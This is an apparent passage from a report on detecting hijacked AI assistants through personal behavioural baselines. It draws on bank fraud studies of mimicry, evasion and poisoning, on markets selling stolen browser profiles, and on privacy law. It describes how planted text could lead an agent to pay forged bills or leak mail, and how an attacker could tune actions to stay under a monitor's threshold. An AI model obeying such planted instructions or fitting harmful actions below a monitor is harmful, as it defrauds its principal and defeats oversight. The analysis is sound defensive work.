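A customer who sends the money herself has much less protection. The new Payment Services Regulation will require banks to refund consumers who pay a criminal posing as their own bank. Consumers must tell the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police, and the bank will then have 15 business days to refund them or explain its refusal. According to The Portugal Brief, the rule won't cover payments to criminals who pose as a relative, a courier or an investment adviser, so it presumably won't cover payment of a forged supplier's bill either.

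The law is less clear about a payment by a hijacked agent. Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough EU legislators agree payments regulation reforms* says that under the new rules, a payment that a fraudster initiates or changes will count as unauthorised, and the payment company will be liable. Ruth could argue that a fraudster who plants an instruction has initiated or changed the payment. Her bank could answer that she gave the assistant permission to pay and that the order the bank received was valid. The forged bill is the harder case for her, because she had asked the assistant to pay whatever was due. Until courts or legislators settle such cases, an operator can't assume that a bank will cover losses from hijackings the operator fails to detect.

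A bank can also refund a customer without recovering the stolen money. Instant transfers leave little time to stop a payment, and European Business Magazine reports that net fraud losses grew by 23%, faster than the number of fraudulent transactions, which suggests that banks are recovering less. But a bank with millions of customers can repay Ruth's €400 from other money and spread the cost across all of them.

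### Email that nobody can recall

Now suppose the hijacked assistant forwards a client's unpublished manuscript to a stranger. Ruth can report it within a minute, but the stranger may already have copied it. The client suffers much of the harm, although he never chose to use the assistant. A court or an insurer might compensate him, but neither can make the manuscript secret again. The loss has no obvious maximum, because a single email could contain anything from one invoice to the passwords for all of Ruth's accounts.

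The size of the possible harm changes which false alarms are worth accepting. If forwarding a month of mail would cause €20,000 of harm, an alert with a precision of 0.8% carries an expected loss of about €160, fifty times that of the €400 payment. Ruth might reasonably accept an hour's delay to avoid that loss. The €20,000 is invented, though, and an operator would have to invent a figure too. Banksealer and Wedge and colleagues could multiply their scores by the amount of each payment, but an email has no amount, so an operator that copied their method unchanged would rank every leak at zero.

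A detection system could set stricter rules for certain types of data and destinations. Anthropic rates the harm from an agent's action on a scale from 0 to 10, with an easily reversed change to a local file at 0 and a leak of a company's entire source code at 10. Its automatic check is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them must leave the automatic mode or run the command herself. Such a rule doesn't require estimating how unusual the action is, but it would be too strict for a translator who sends confidential documents to clients every day. For her, the system could use the baseline to identify new recipients and apply the strict rule only to them.

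The operator can also hold some emails before they leave so that they can be recalled. If the assistant tries to send an attachment to an address Ruth has never used, the system could keep the message in her outbox for an hour and notify her. Most of her mail would still go out immediately, and a false alarm would delay an email by an hour at most. The delay wouldn't help if she never looked at the notice, so the operator might require her approval before the assistant sends whole mail folders or identity documents.

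Marking the message about the contract deadline as read presents the opposite problem. Ruth can undo this with one click, but only if she finds out before the deadline passes. The detector won't flag such an ordinary action, but a short daily list of the messages her assistant marked, moved or deleted would give her a chance to notice it without an alert.

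## How attackers adapt to profiles

Most of the detection rates so far are for attackers who made little effort to look normal. Every threshold lets through actions that score below it, so an attacker who can guess the threshold will choose such actions. This is called mimicry. Attackers can also try to change the profile, or commit a kind of fraud that the profile doesn't measure.

### What fits under the threshold

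An attacker who uses mimicry wants to gain as much as possible without raising an alert. If $g(a_i)$ is the gain from action $a_i$, the attacker picks a series of actions to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i g(a_i) \quad\text{while}\quad s(a_i \mid H) < \theta \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $s$ is the anomaly score and $\theta$ the threshold, as before. A profile can therefore limit the harm even when it catches nothing.

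To see how much harm still fits, take the profile that gave Ruth's forged bill a score of 2.9, with a threshold of 2.7:

| Payment by the hijacked assistant, in working hours | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| €400 to a forged account for a supplier Ruth has paid 12 times | 2.9 | Yes |
| €900 to an invented supplier | 5.3 | Yes |
| €490 to an invented supplier | 2.6 | No |
| €490 to the same invented supplier a month later | 1.0 | No |

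A payment to the invented supplier gets the same score as a payment to a new plumber, because Ruth sometimes pays someone new. The second payment to the supplier scores lower because the supplier is now in her records.

This profile limits each payment to a new supplier to less than €500, but not the number of payments. The operator could add monthly limits like Banksealer's, set at the average plus one standard deviation. Suppose Ruth's assistant pays out €1,400 in an average month, with a standard deviation of €400. The limit is then €1,800. Without a profile, an attacker could empty her account in a day, but under this limit they could take €400 in an average month, or about €4,800 a year.

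The limit is much weaker for email. Suppose ten of the 700 emails Ruth sent last year went to new addresses. Because she often attaches translations, sending a stranger one client's unpublished manuscript scores only about 4.3, compared with 13 for sending a whole mail folder. If the attacker is already one of her 31 correspondents, the score is close to zero, although the client loses just as much.

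### Thieves who copied their victims

Carminati and colleagues (2018) built a tool that solves this maximisation problem against Banksealer. They assumed that the thief had infected the customer's computer, knew how Banksealer worked and could see the customer's past payments. The thief could choose only the amount and time of each payment, which had to go over the customer's own connection to an account the thief controlled. The tool searched for the payments that would let the thief steal the most while staying low in the bank's ranking and within the customer's usual daily and monthly limits.

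The simulated thieves trained a copy of Banksealer on one month of payments and used it to score the next month's, to find customers whose profiles left room for fraud. In the sparse version of the attack, they made 1% of the fraudulent payments that the tool had generated, or roughly 100. This lowered their risk of detection, but they stole about a hundredth as much as they could have.

| Payments the bank inspects | Frauds found, customers with enough history | Frauds found, all customers |
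|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of the ranking | 19–20% | 5–8% |
| Top 5% | 100% | 30–43% |
| Top 11% | 100% | 100% |

In the same top 1%, Banksealer had found 45% of the redirected payments within Italy, which didn't imitate the victim's spending. Mimicry therefore cut the detection rate by more than half, even for customers the bank knew well.

The bank could still find every fraud by checking more payments. Its analysts could check between 1% and 5% of all payments, and the top 5% came to about 3,000. Once the researchers included customers with little history, finding every fraud meant checking about 8,000 payments, more than the analysts could check.

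The thieves aimed for the lower half or the lower three quarters of the ranking, but all their payments from well-known customers ranked in the top 5%. They evidently misjudged the payments' scores, perhaps because they learned from one month of data while the bank used seven.

Banksealer's temporal profile, which had worked best against small daily thefts, did worst against this attack because the thief knew the profile's limits and designed the attack to stay below them.

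Carminati and colleagues argue that personal profiles make mimicry harder because a thief must watch each victim long enough to learn her habits, whereas a thief who works out the limits of a pooled profile can use them on any customer. The argument is plausible, but they ran their mimicry attack only against personal profiles, so they didn't measure the difference. They also knew of no banking Trojan at the time that used mimicry.

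### Learning from a month of payments

In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, another team from the same university (Carminati, Santini and colleagues) studied how much a thief needs to know to avoid detection. They simulated thieves who used malware on the victim's device to read one month of payments, about 18 on average, from the banking application. The thieves also trained their own fraud detector on an old set of payment records from the same bank, and made only the payments that it passed.

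The thieves planned 20 payments of €2,500 per victim, ten of €10,000 or five of €15,000. The researchers tried all three plans against six detectors, each of which flagged the riskiest 1% of payments. These results are for thieves who knew nothing about the bank's detector:

| Detector | Ordinary frauds caught | Adapted frauds missed | Victims for whom it flagged a fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
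| Random forest with an anomaly detector and analysts' feedback | 90% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 94% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Neural network | 87% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Banksealer | 12% | 75–95% | 6–26% |
| Logistic regression | 46% | 98–100% | 0–5% |

The study's full results vary more than the 60% to 100% evasion range given in its abstract. Thieves with one month of history got between 52% and 100% of their payments past the detectors, including in tests where they knew which features the bank used. When they had the bank's own training data, the range was 45% to 100%. Neither knowing the features nor having the training data helped consistently, so keeping them secret would have done little to protect the bank.

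The first column shows how much of this evasion came from adaptation. The random forest missed about 4% of ordinary frauds and at least 60% of adapted ones. Banksealer missed most frauds of either kind, so its high evasion rate is weak evidence of the thieves' skill. The researchers had left it with the bank analysts' settings, which treated mainly payments from foreign countries as suspicious.

The last column is more encouraging for banks. The random forest flagged at least one payment for 93% of victims under the plan with the most payments, compared with 68% under the plan with the fewest. A thief who makes several payments has to evade the detector each time, and one alert may be enough to stop the rest. A hijacked agent that needs only one payment or email would have to evade detection only once.

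When the thieves had an exact copy of the detector, they evaded it every time, but the choice of detector still affected how much they could steal. Under the plan with the largest payments, they hoped to take €24 million in total. They got €23.2 million past logistic regression but only €7.7 million past the random forest, because their copy of the forest rejected most of the payments they had planned.

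All the frauds in this study were synthetic, and the attackers had records from the target bank, which would be hard to get in practice. On the other hand, the amounts were large, and an attacker who wanted €400 from Ruth would have a smaller sum to hide.

### Fraud that changes the profile

A detector must keep updating its profile of a person because people's habits change. In poisoning, an attacker exploits these updates to make the detector accept more fraud. When a bank misses a fraudulent payment, it records the payment as genuine and trains the next version of its detector on it.

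In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues tested poisoning on real Italian bank records with simulated thieves. The thieves stole from 30 customers over two months, while the bank retrained its detector every one or two weeks. The thieves screened possible payments with their own detector, which rejected about nine in ten. When the bank accepted their first payments, they gradually tried to steal more.

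Thieves with limited knowledge of the bank's detector took between €41,995 and €388,342 in total. The detector protected 53% to 91% of the victims, but its median time to flag a fraud ranged from about three to 16 days. The amount stolen grew by an average of 21% to 128% a week. At 40% a week, a theft would grow about tenfold in seven weeks. Thieves with full knowledge of the detector took up to €1.03 million, and the bank flagged none of their payments.

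The bank's detectors were trained on data pooled across customers, but many of their inputs summarised the individual customer's past, such as how much she had recently sent to the same account. An accepted fraud therefore changed both the victim's history and the training data. The published results don't separate these two effects. With only 30 victims, much of the growth may have come from changes to their histories, the effect that matters most for a personal baseline.

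Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that even many fraudsters working together would struggle to influence a model by poisoning its training data, because banks process a huge number of payments every day. They add that poisoning becomes easier if the model gives recent payments more weight, as detectors often do to keep up with drift.

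Their argument about volume is less reassuring for a personal baseline. Ruth's assistant makes only 66 payments a year, so a few false entries can change her profile noticeably. If an attacker took €400 every month and the operator counted those payments as normal, her monthly average would eventually rise from €1,400 to €1,800, and her limit from €1,800 to about €2,200. The attacker could then take another €400 a month without exceeding the limit. Account signatures leave high-scoring events out of the profile, but that rule wouldn't exclude these payments, because they score low.

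Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence in which they altered genuine payments to resemble a careful thief's, labelled them as fraud and added them to the training data. For the XGBoost detector, this reduced theft to zero in four of six tests against thieves with limited knowledge. The results for other detectors were less consistent, and in one test the thieves stole 32% more than without the defence. Against thieves with full knowledge, the defence cut losses by 18% to 84%.

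This protection also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. A false-alarm rate of 5% would rise to between 5.7% and 9.1%. Lunghi and colleagues warn that a bank that overestimates the threat from adaptive attackers will deal with extra false alarms every day for protection it may not need. Most of the alerts an agent's operator receives are already false, so the increase could make the detector unusable.

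An easier precaution would be for the operator to add a new payee to Ruth's profile only after she had confirmed it outside the assistant. Her profile would then adapt more slowly, and she would have to answer more questions.

### Browser profiles for sale

Some websites check logins against a customer's history, as in the LinkedIn study, and criminals have adapted to these checks on a large scale. *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (Campobasso and Allodi, 2020) describes an invitation-only Russian market that sold the means to pass them.

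Malware on a victim's computer collected passwords, cookies and browser details. The market sold this data with software that reproduced the victim's browser on the buyer's computer, and buyers could route their connection through the victim's usual area. The market offered profiles of about 262,000 victims at prices from $0.70 to $96, and half cost $5 or less. It also kept many profiles up to date after the infection.

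Buyers paid more for profiles that gave access to money. An account with a cryptocurrency service added about $10 to the price, and one with a bank or payment service added about $6. Campobasso and Allodi's later study, *Know Your Cybercriminal*, followed one such market for 161 days and estimated that it sold up to about 700 profiles a day, worth up to $4,000 altogether.

The FBI and police forces in other countries shut down the best-known market of this type, Genesis Market, in April 2023. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Genesis Market Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, the market had offered data from more than 1.5 million computers since 2018, including device "fingerprints" for getting around anti-fraud systems. Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, counted about 460,000 devices on offer at the time of the takedown. Buyers received a notice when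 a victim changed a password, according to the Dutch Police.

These sales suggest that login profiles were enough of an obstacle for criminals to pay to get around them, and that doing so was cheap. The sales don't show how often it worked, and Campobasso and Allodi couldn't test the software because they bought no profiles, for ethical reasons. They cite earlier research on stolen accounts, in which attackers who had profile data from phishing sites were 40 times as likely to succeed as those who had only leaked passwords.

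The markets sold copies of the victim's browser, which helped a thief log in. The thief still had to decide how much to take and where to send it, so a profile of the victim's payments could catch the theft. An attacker who hijacks Ruth's assistant doesn't need such a market, because the assistant already passes these identity checks.

### Fraud that moves elsewhere

Attackers can avoid a defence instead of defeating it. When chip cards made it hard to use copied cards in shops, criminals concentrated on online purchases, which the chip doesn't protect.

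UK Finance's figures fit this account. By 2025, remote purchases accounted for 71% of all British card losses and counterfeit cards for less than 1%. The growth of online shopping explains some of this, so we can't tell from the figures how many criminals changed methods because of the chip.

An operator that profiles only payments should expect attackers to turn to email, files and calendars. A stolen manuscript may be worth less to an attacker than a bank transfer, but an attacker who wants information or disruption loses nothing by switching. Attackers may also look for principals with short histories. The simulated thieves in the 2018 study chose customers whose profiles would make fraud hard to detect, and customers with little history were the hardest to protect.

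### Attackers who cannot see the profile

The bank studies assumed that the thief could watch the victim, but somebody who plants an instruction in an email may know nothing about the people whose agents will read it. A €2,000 payment will look routine for a business but very unusual for Ruth. A €50 payment will fit most people's habits but earn the attacker very little. An attacker facing personal baselines must therefore accept small gains, take more risk or research each victim.

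The attacker also learns slowly. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a fraudster who gets a payment through can't be sure it went unnoticed, because an investigator may block the card later. Each test uses up a stolen card, and the bank's detector may change before the fraudster has learned much about it. The fraudster can't see some of the features the detector uses, such as the number of recent frauds at a particular shop's terminal.

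Attackers who try to hijack agents face some of these obstacles too. An attacker who receives no money can't tell whether the agent ignored the planted text, the operator blocked the payment or Ruth refused it. However, a planted email costs almost nothing to send, so the attacker can fail far more often than a thief with a limited supply of cards.

Poisoning by repeated hijacking should be difficult. If one planted text in a hundred works, and each attempt is independent, an attack that needs two successes will work once in 10,000 attempts. But an attacker can become familiar to Ruth's assistant without hijacking it. Ruth answers enquiries from strangers, so anyone who asks for a quotation and gets a reply becomes one of her correspondents. A baseline that treats every past correspondent as safe would give a later leak to that address a low score.

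### What a hijacked agent can look up

An attacker who doesn't know Ruth's usual behaviour may be able to learn it after hijacking her assistant. The assistant's work requires it to search her mailbox, open old invoices and see her saved payees, and these records contain much of the history that defines her normal behaviour. The thieves in the 2020 study needed malware to get one month of a victim's payments, while the assistant may have access to several years.

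This weakens the main argument for personal baselines as a defence against mimicry. The attacker no longer has to study Ruth before writing the email. The same planted text could go to a thousand people, and each hijacked agent could fit the harmful action to its own principal's habits. Carminati and colleagues expected the work of learning each victim's habits to slow thieves down, but a hijacked agent could do that work with a few extra tool calls.

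It is unclear whether today's agents would do this reliably. A planted text that calls for research as well as a harmful action gives the model more chances to recognise the attack or make a mistake. The extra searches would also appear in the operator's log, but they would be hard to distinguish from legitimate work because the assistant often searches old mail to answer a client or pay a bill. The hijackings in Shavit's experiment didn't adapt to the principals' profiles, so the detection rate for hijackings that do adapt may be even lower than 7%.

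An operator can keep the detector's threshold, its feature weights and other principals' records from the agent, which doesn't need to read them. Keeping them secret is sensible, but the bank experiments suggest that it won't be enough. Thieves who knew nothing about the detector did nearly as well as those who knew which features it used.

Details that the attacker can't freely change are more useful to score, but some agent detectors rely heavily on features that an attacker controls. In the bank studies, thieves could adjust the amount and the time, but the money still had to reach an account they could use. The new account number on Ruth's forged bill should therefore count for more than all the details that match.

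To detect information theft, a monitor can check the receiving address, because an attacker can't easily take over one that Ruth has trusted for years. This check won't detect an attacker who has taken over a trusted client's mailbox, or one who only wants Ruth to miss a deadline.

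## The privacy cost of keeping profiles

An operator can tell that Ruth has trusted an address for years only if it keeps a record of her correspondents for that long. Someone could steal that record or use it for another purpose. The added risk depends on how much of this information the operator already stores, since an assistant that handles Ruth's mail sees most of it anyway.

### What the record contains

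The EU's new Payment Services Regulation will limit the data that banks may use to monitor payments. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the compromise text from April, allows the payer's bank to use data on her typical behaviour, payment history, devices and internet addresses, as well as details of the transaction and the payee, and information from other banks.

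Even these data may reveal Ruth's health, religion or politics, for example through a payment to a clinic, a church or a trade union. The text therefore requires safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), and a log of who has looked at the data.

An agent's log can go much further. These examples assume that the operator keeps everything the assistant reads and does:

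| Part of Ruth's life | Bank's record | Agent's record |
|---|---|---|
| Health | €60 to a clinic | The reason for the appointment and the test results |
| Work | Payments from publishers | Unpublished manuscripts, fees and missed deadlines |
| Friends and family | Occasional transfers | Whom she writes to, how often and about what |
| Interests and worries | Shops and subscriptions | Searches of the web and her mailbox |

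Much of this information concerns other people. A thousand principals with 31 correspondents each could bring up to 31,000 people into the operator's records. Ruth agreed to use the assistant, but the client who emails her about his illness didn't. A bank also holds data about payees who never dealt with it, though usually little more than a name, an account number and the amounts paid.

### How few purchases identify a person

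Removing names from such records doesn't make them anonymous. *Unique in the shopping mall* (De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The data contained no names or account numbers, but each purchase was listed with the shop, the day, the price and a code that was the same for all of that customer's purchases.

The researchers asked how much an outsider would need to know to find one customer's record. Let $I_p$ be $p$ purchases that the outsider knows about, and let $S(I_p)$ be the set of customers whose records contain all of them. The outsider finds the right record when

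$$|S(I_p)| = 1.$$

For example, a colleague might know that Ruth went to a certain bakery on Monday and a certain restaurant on Tuesday. If only one customer in the records did both, the colleague can read the rest of her purchases. Knowing the shop and day of four randomly chosen purchases was enough to single out 90% of customers. Also knowing the approximate prices increased the risk of identification by 22% on average.

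Making the data less precise gave limited protection. In one test, the researchers grouped the shops into clusters of 350, replaced exact days with 15-day periods and used broad price bands. Four purchases were then enough to identify fewer than 15% of customers, but ten were enough to identify more than 80%.

These figures measure how often a record was unique within the data. If the data covered only some of the country's cardholders, an outsider who found a single match couldn't be certain that it was the right person. Someone who stole an operator's whole database and knew that Ruth used its assistant would have less reason to doubt a match.

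De Montjoye and colleagues expected browsing and transport records to be similarly easy to identify, because there are many possible websites or journeys and each person uses only a few. Each person also emails only a few of the many possible correspondents. There seems to be no comparable test of agent logs, but knowing three or four of Ruth's clients would probably be enough to identify her. An operator that shares "anonymous" logs with researchers or a security company should therefore expect some principals to be identifiable.

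Fraudsters would also have reason to steal the profile. Criminals already buy stolen browser profiles, and a list of Ruth's suppliers, their accounts and her usual payments would help them forge a convincing bill. A hijacked assistant could look up much of this, but only for its own principal, whereas a theft from the operator could expose every principal at once.

### Legitimate interests and automated decisions

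The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a contract that makes the data necessary. An organisation can also rely on its legitimate interests, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh them. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, recognise fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests if the processing is strictly necessary. A list of Ruth's payees would be easier to justify on this basis than a permanent archive of her mail.

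Stricter rules apply to data about health, religion, political opinions and trade union membership, so an operator can't rely on legitimate interests alone to process it. Ruth could give explicit consent for facts about herself, but not for facts about her client's illness. Keeping only the client's address and a count of messages would reduce the problem, though an address at a cancer clinic can still reveal something about health.

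The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The main case on scoring is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's Court of Justice. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

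According to the law firm Michalsons, the court ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it. How lenders used the score therefore mattered, and Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the restriction on such decisions is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

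A security company that scores agents' actions could be in SCHUFA's position if operators block whatever it scores highly. Adding a human reviewer who approves every block might not change that. But the decision must also affect the principal significantly. Asking Ruth to confirm a payment probably doesn't, whereas closing her account might. Blocking the deposit on her holiday house falls between the two, and the ruling on credit scores doesn't settle whether that effect is significant enough.

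The GDPR allows such automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and provides safeguards. When an operator relies on the contract or on consent, it must let Ruth give her side, contest the decision and have a person intervene. The GDPR also entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved.

That explanation could help an attacker, which is one reason operators may want to keep their methods secret. But secrecy made little difference in the bank experiments described earlier. An operator could therefore tell Ruth that it flagged a payment because the supplier's account had changed, without losing much protection.

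### Payment law requires a profile

Banks have a firmer legal basis because the law requires them to monitor payments. *General authentication requirements*, an article of the current EU regulation on payment authentication, requires payment companies to take into account what is typical of the user. They must also consider at least the amount, known fraud patterns, lists of stolen credentials, signs of malware, and abnormal use of any device or software they supplied.

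The new Payment Services Regulation makes this duty stricter. Under the April text, the payer's bank must check a payment before sending it, and the recipient's bank must check it before releasing the money. If the payer's bank can't show her that both checks took place, it must refund her unless she acted fraudulently. This gives banks a strong reason to keep evidence of their monitoring as well as the profiles.

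The text also allows banks to store monitoring data only as long as necessary, and never for more than five years after the customer leaves. Banks must exchange certain information when they have objective reasons to suspect a customer of fraud, but a payer's bank must not share its description of her typical behaviour. The Council of the European Union thus treats this description as more sensitive than an account number or a payment record, both of which banks may share in such cases.

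The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*), but the regulation still needs Parliament's final vote. It will enter into force on the twentieth day after publication (Arthur Cox, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*). With the 21-month delay mentioned earlier, banks will have until at least the autumn of 2028 to comply with most of it. The rules extending the check of a payee's name to all credit transfers will apply six months after the rest (The Portugal Brief).

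These rules apply to payment companies. They neither require nor authorise the operator of Ruth's assistant to profile her email, and they set no maximum storage period for such a profile. The operator would have to justify its choices under the GDPR's general principles, which include collecting only necessary data and keeping them no longer than necessary.

### When the principal is an employee

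Suppose Ruth takes a job at a publisher, which gives her an AI assistant. The publisher is now the principal, but the profile still describes Ruth. It shows when she starts work, how many messages she answers and whom she contacts. Her consent would be a weak legal basis for keeping the profile, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had read an engineer's messages on a work account, including private ones to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him for personal use of the account. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life. They should have checked, among other things, whether the company had told him about the monitoring in advance, how intrusive it was, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

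The less intrusive method might be to compare each of the agent's actions with its current task, which doesn't require a long record of the employee's habits. The publisher would then have to explain what the personal baseline adds. It could reasonably cite the risk of forged bills, but that risk justifies keeping a record of suppliers' accounts rather than Ruth's working hours.

The profile is kept to detect hijackings, and the GDPR restricts using it for a different purpose, such as judging Ruth's work. The GDPR also lets EU countries add their own rules for employees' data. The EU's AI Act lists systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. An employer could reduce the temptation to use profiles this way by giving the security team access to alerts while keeping individual profiles from managers.

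### Who gets the false alarms

An average false-alarm rate can hide large differences between people. Suppose an operator runs assistants for 1,000 principals, each with 200 legitimate actions a day. Most have regular habits, but 100 travel often, change jobs or take on unfamiliar work:

| | Regular habits | Irregular habits |
|---|---|---|
| Principals | 900 | 100 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.05% | 0.55% |
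| One false alarm per principal | Every 10 days | Every 22 hours |
| Share of all false alarms | 45% | 55% |

With these invented numbers, the average false alarm rate is 0.1%, as in the earlier example of Ruth's alerts, but a tenth of the principals get more than half the false alarms. This kind of imbalance is why an operator should measure false alarms for each principal as well as across the whole service.

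The choice of baseline affects who gets false alarms. A pooled baseline tends to flag people whose habits differ from the majority's, such as someone who regularly works at night or sends money to relatives abroad. A personal baseline can learn unusual habits if they are regular, but it helps less when a person's habits keep changing.

The simple score used for Ruth's payments may give newcomers few false alarms but little protection, because a new value adds only 1.4 to the score after three payments. If the operator uses a pooled baseline until it has more data on a newcomer, the newcomer gets more protection but will be flagged for differing from everyone else.

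We have little direct evidence about how this works in payments. There are no official counts of wrongly declined payments, either overall or by type of customer. The Spanish bank study didn't report which customers had fewer false alarms once the model used their card history.

De Montjoye and colleagues could identify 93% of women and 89% of men from four purchases, and 93% of people with high incomes compared with 88% of those with low incomes. These groups differed most in how they divided their shopping among shops. A profile that scores the choice of shop might therefore also produce different false-alarm rates for these groups, but the study didn't test this.

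European rules impose a burden on travellers. An unusual location or device rules out the exemption for low-risk payments, so the bank must ask for strong authentication unless another exemption applies. That is a minor interruption for someone with a working phone, but it may stop the payment for someone whose phone was stolen abroad. The new regulation will partly address this by barring banks from making authentication depend on owning a smartphone, unless the customer has agreed to an app-only service.

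Losing an account is much worse than having a payment declined. The April text forbids a bank to end a customer relationship solely because of another bank's fraud information without assessing that information itself. This should prevent customers from automatically losing their accounts elsewhere because of one bank's mistake. The text requires banks to report refunds and refusals of refunds but doesn't mention mistaken blocks or closures, so these reports won't show how often such mistakes happen.

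An operator could set a separate threshold for each principal so that everyone gets about the same number of false alarms. People with irregular habits would then have higher thresholds and less protection. Ruth's forged bill scored 2.9, for example, so any higher threshold would let it through. It might be better to let someone who travels announce a trip, through a channel that the assistant can't use, so that the operator can expect unfamiliar payments for a few days.

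### Keeping the profile on the device

Ruth's phone or computer could hold the profile and score each action before the assistant carries it out. The operator would receive the result but not the history. Shao and colleagues designed their personal assistant in a similar way. A model on the user's own machine monitors the screen, so the raw screen content never has to leave the machine. The design works on a single consumer device, but their examples are a high-end graphics card and a small AI computer.

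A payment profile needs far less computing power. The telephone signatures described earlier took only 200 bytes each, so an ordinary phone could easily store a profile of Ruth's payments and correspondents.

The operator could no longer compare principals, so it couldn't see that twenty unrelated assistants had started paying the same new account, which may be the clearest sign of a large attack. Its investigators would also have less information, and Ruth would have to start a new profile if she lost the device and had no backup. The profile would also have to be stored where the assistant couldn't access it, since a hijacked assistant could otherwise read or change it.

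The privacy gained by keeping Ruth's profile on her phone depends on where the assistant runs. If it runs on the operator's servers, her emails and payments pass through them anyway. Keeping the profile on her phone then prevents one extra copy, but the operator still has to delete its own logs.

### Storing counts, and for how long

The operator can also keep counts and discard the text. Salesforce's system, described in *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, finds unusual sessions without reading customers' prompts. Discarding the text removes most of what would be embarrassing or commercially sensitive in Ruth's log, but it also removes context, such as a request for a complete stock check, that could explain an odd action.

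A profile can also hide the names and account numbers that its counts refer to. The operator could run each account number $x$ through a one-way function with a secret key $k$ and store only the result, $h_k(x)$. When a new bill arrives, the system computes the same function for its account number and checks whether the result matches a stored one. The key matters because a thief could otherwise try every plausible account number or email address until one matched.

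This would be enough to catch Ruth's forged bill, since the system needs to detect only that the supplier's account has changed. It would be less useful for spotting an address that differs from a client's by one letter, because the function gives completely different results for similar inputs. The system also couldn't show Ruth the supplier's old account number, although it could store the last four digits to show her instead. The card study also showed that a record without names can still identify someone by its pattern.

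Deleting old data leaves less for a thief to steal, but it weakens the profile. Suppose Ruth's operator kept only the last 90 days. It would have three payments to her monthly supplier instead of twelve, so a changed account would add 1.4 to the score instead of 2.6. The forged bill would score about 1.7, well below the threshold of 2.7. The operator could restore the alert by using the rate at which payees change accounts across all principals, but not for a supplier she pays once a year.

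An operator can keep the profile for longer than the full log. It could delete emails and tool calls after a few weeks and keep only the counts for each supplier and correspondent. Investigators would then have less evidence if a hijacking was discovered late, for example when a real supplier asks for its money two months afterwards.

### Learning from many principals without pooling their data

Two other techniques help mainly with the pooled part of a detector. In federated learning, each device trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. A server averages them:

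$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the model trained on device $k$, $n_k$ is the number of examples on that device and $n$ is the total. The operator never receives the underlying emails or payments. However, the changes can reveal something about the data that produced them, and the operator can't inspect those data for poisoning. The method also doesn't solve the shortage of confirmed hijackings, since each device would still need correct labels.

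Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published result, usually by adding random noise. A procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of results $R$,

$$P[M(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in R].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy but requires more noise. Suppose an operator counts how many principals paid a particular new account today. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the true number is 20, the operator will still see from the noisy count that something is wrong. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the standard deviation is about 14, and the noise could hide the problem.

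Differential privacy is a poor fit for Ruth's personal baseline. At $\varepsilon = 1$, no result could be more than about 2.7 times as likely with her data as without them. That protects her by hiding what her history contributes, but a personal baseline is built only from that history. An operator could use differential privacy for shared statistics, such as how often suppliers change accounts, and store the personal part separately.

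### Reusing what an assistant already remembers

Many assistants build a model of their user for reasons unrelated to security. The assistant that Shao and colleagues built keeps dated notes on what the user has been doing and combines them into general statements about her. It retrieves these when deciding whether to offer help, and the component that carries out tasks can also search them. An operator whose assistant has such a memory might see no harm in also using it to detect hijackings.

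If the operator already stores the same data, a few extra counts add little to what a thief could steal. Reusing that data may even be better for privacy than collecting it twice. But reuse can also increase exposure, because the operator might keep old data longer to improve detection, or let security analysts read notes that previously only the assistant used. Ruth might also be unable to delete the memory without losing her protection.

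Reusing the agent's memory to detect hijacking adds much more privacy risk when that memory is stored only on Ruth's device, because sending it to a central security service would create a new copy of information that was meant to stay there.

A personalisation memory is also poorly suited to security. It may contain a guess that Ruth is worried about her health, which is no help in checking whether a bill is genuine, but lack the account number her supplier has used for a year. The assistant needs to read and update this memory to be helpful, so a hijacked assistant might be able to do the same. A small, separate record of payees, accounts and correspondents that the assistant can't change would be safer and expose less about Ruth.
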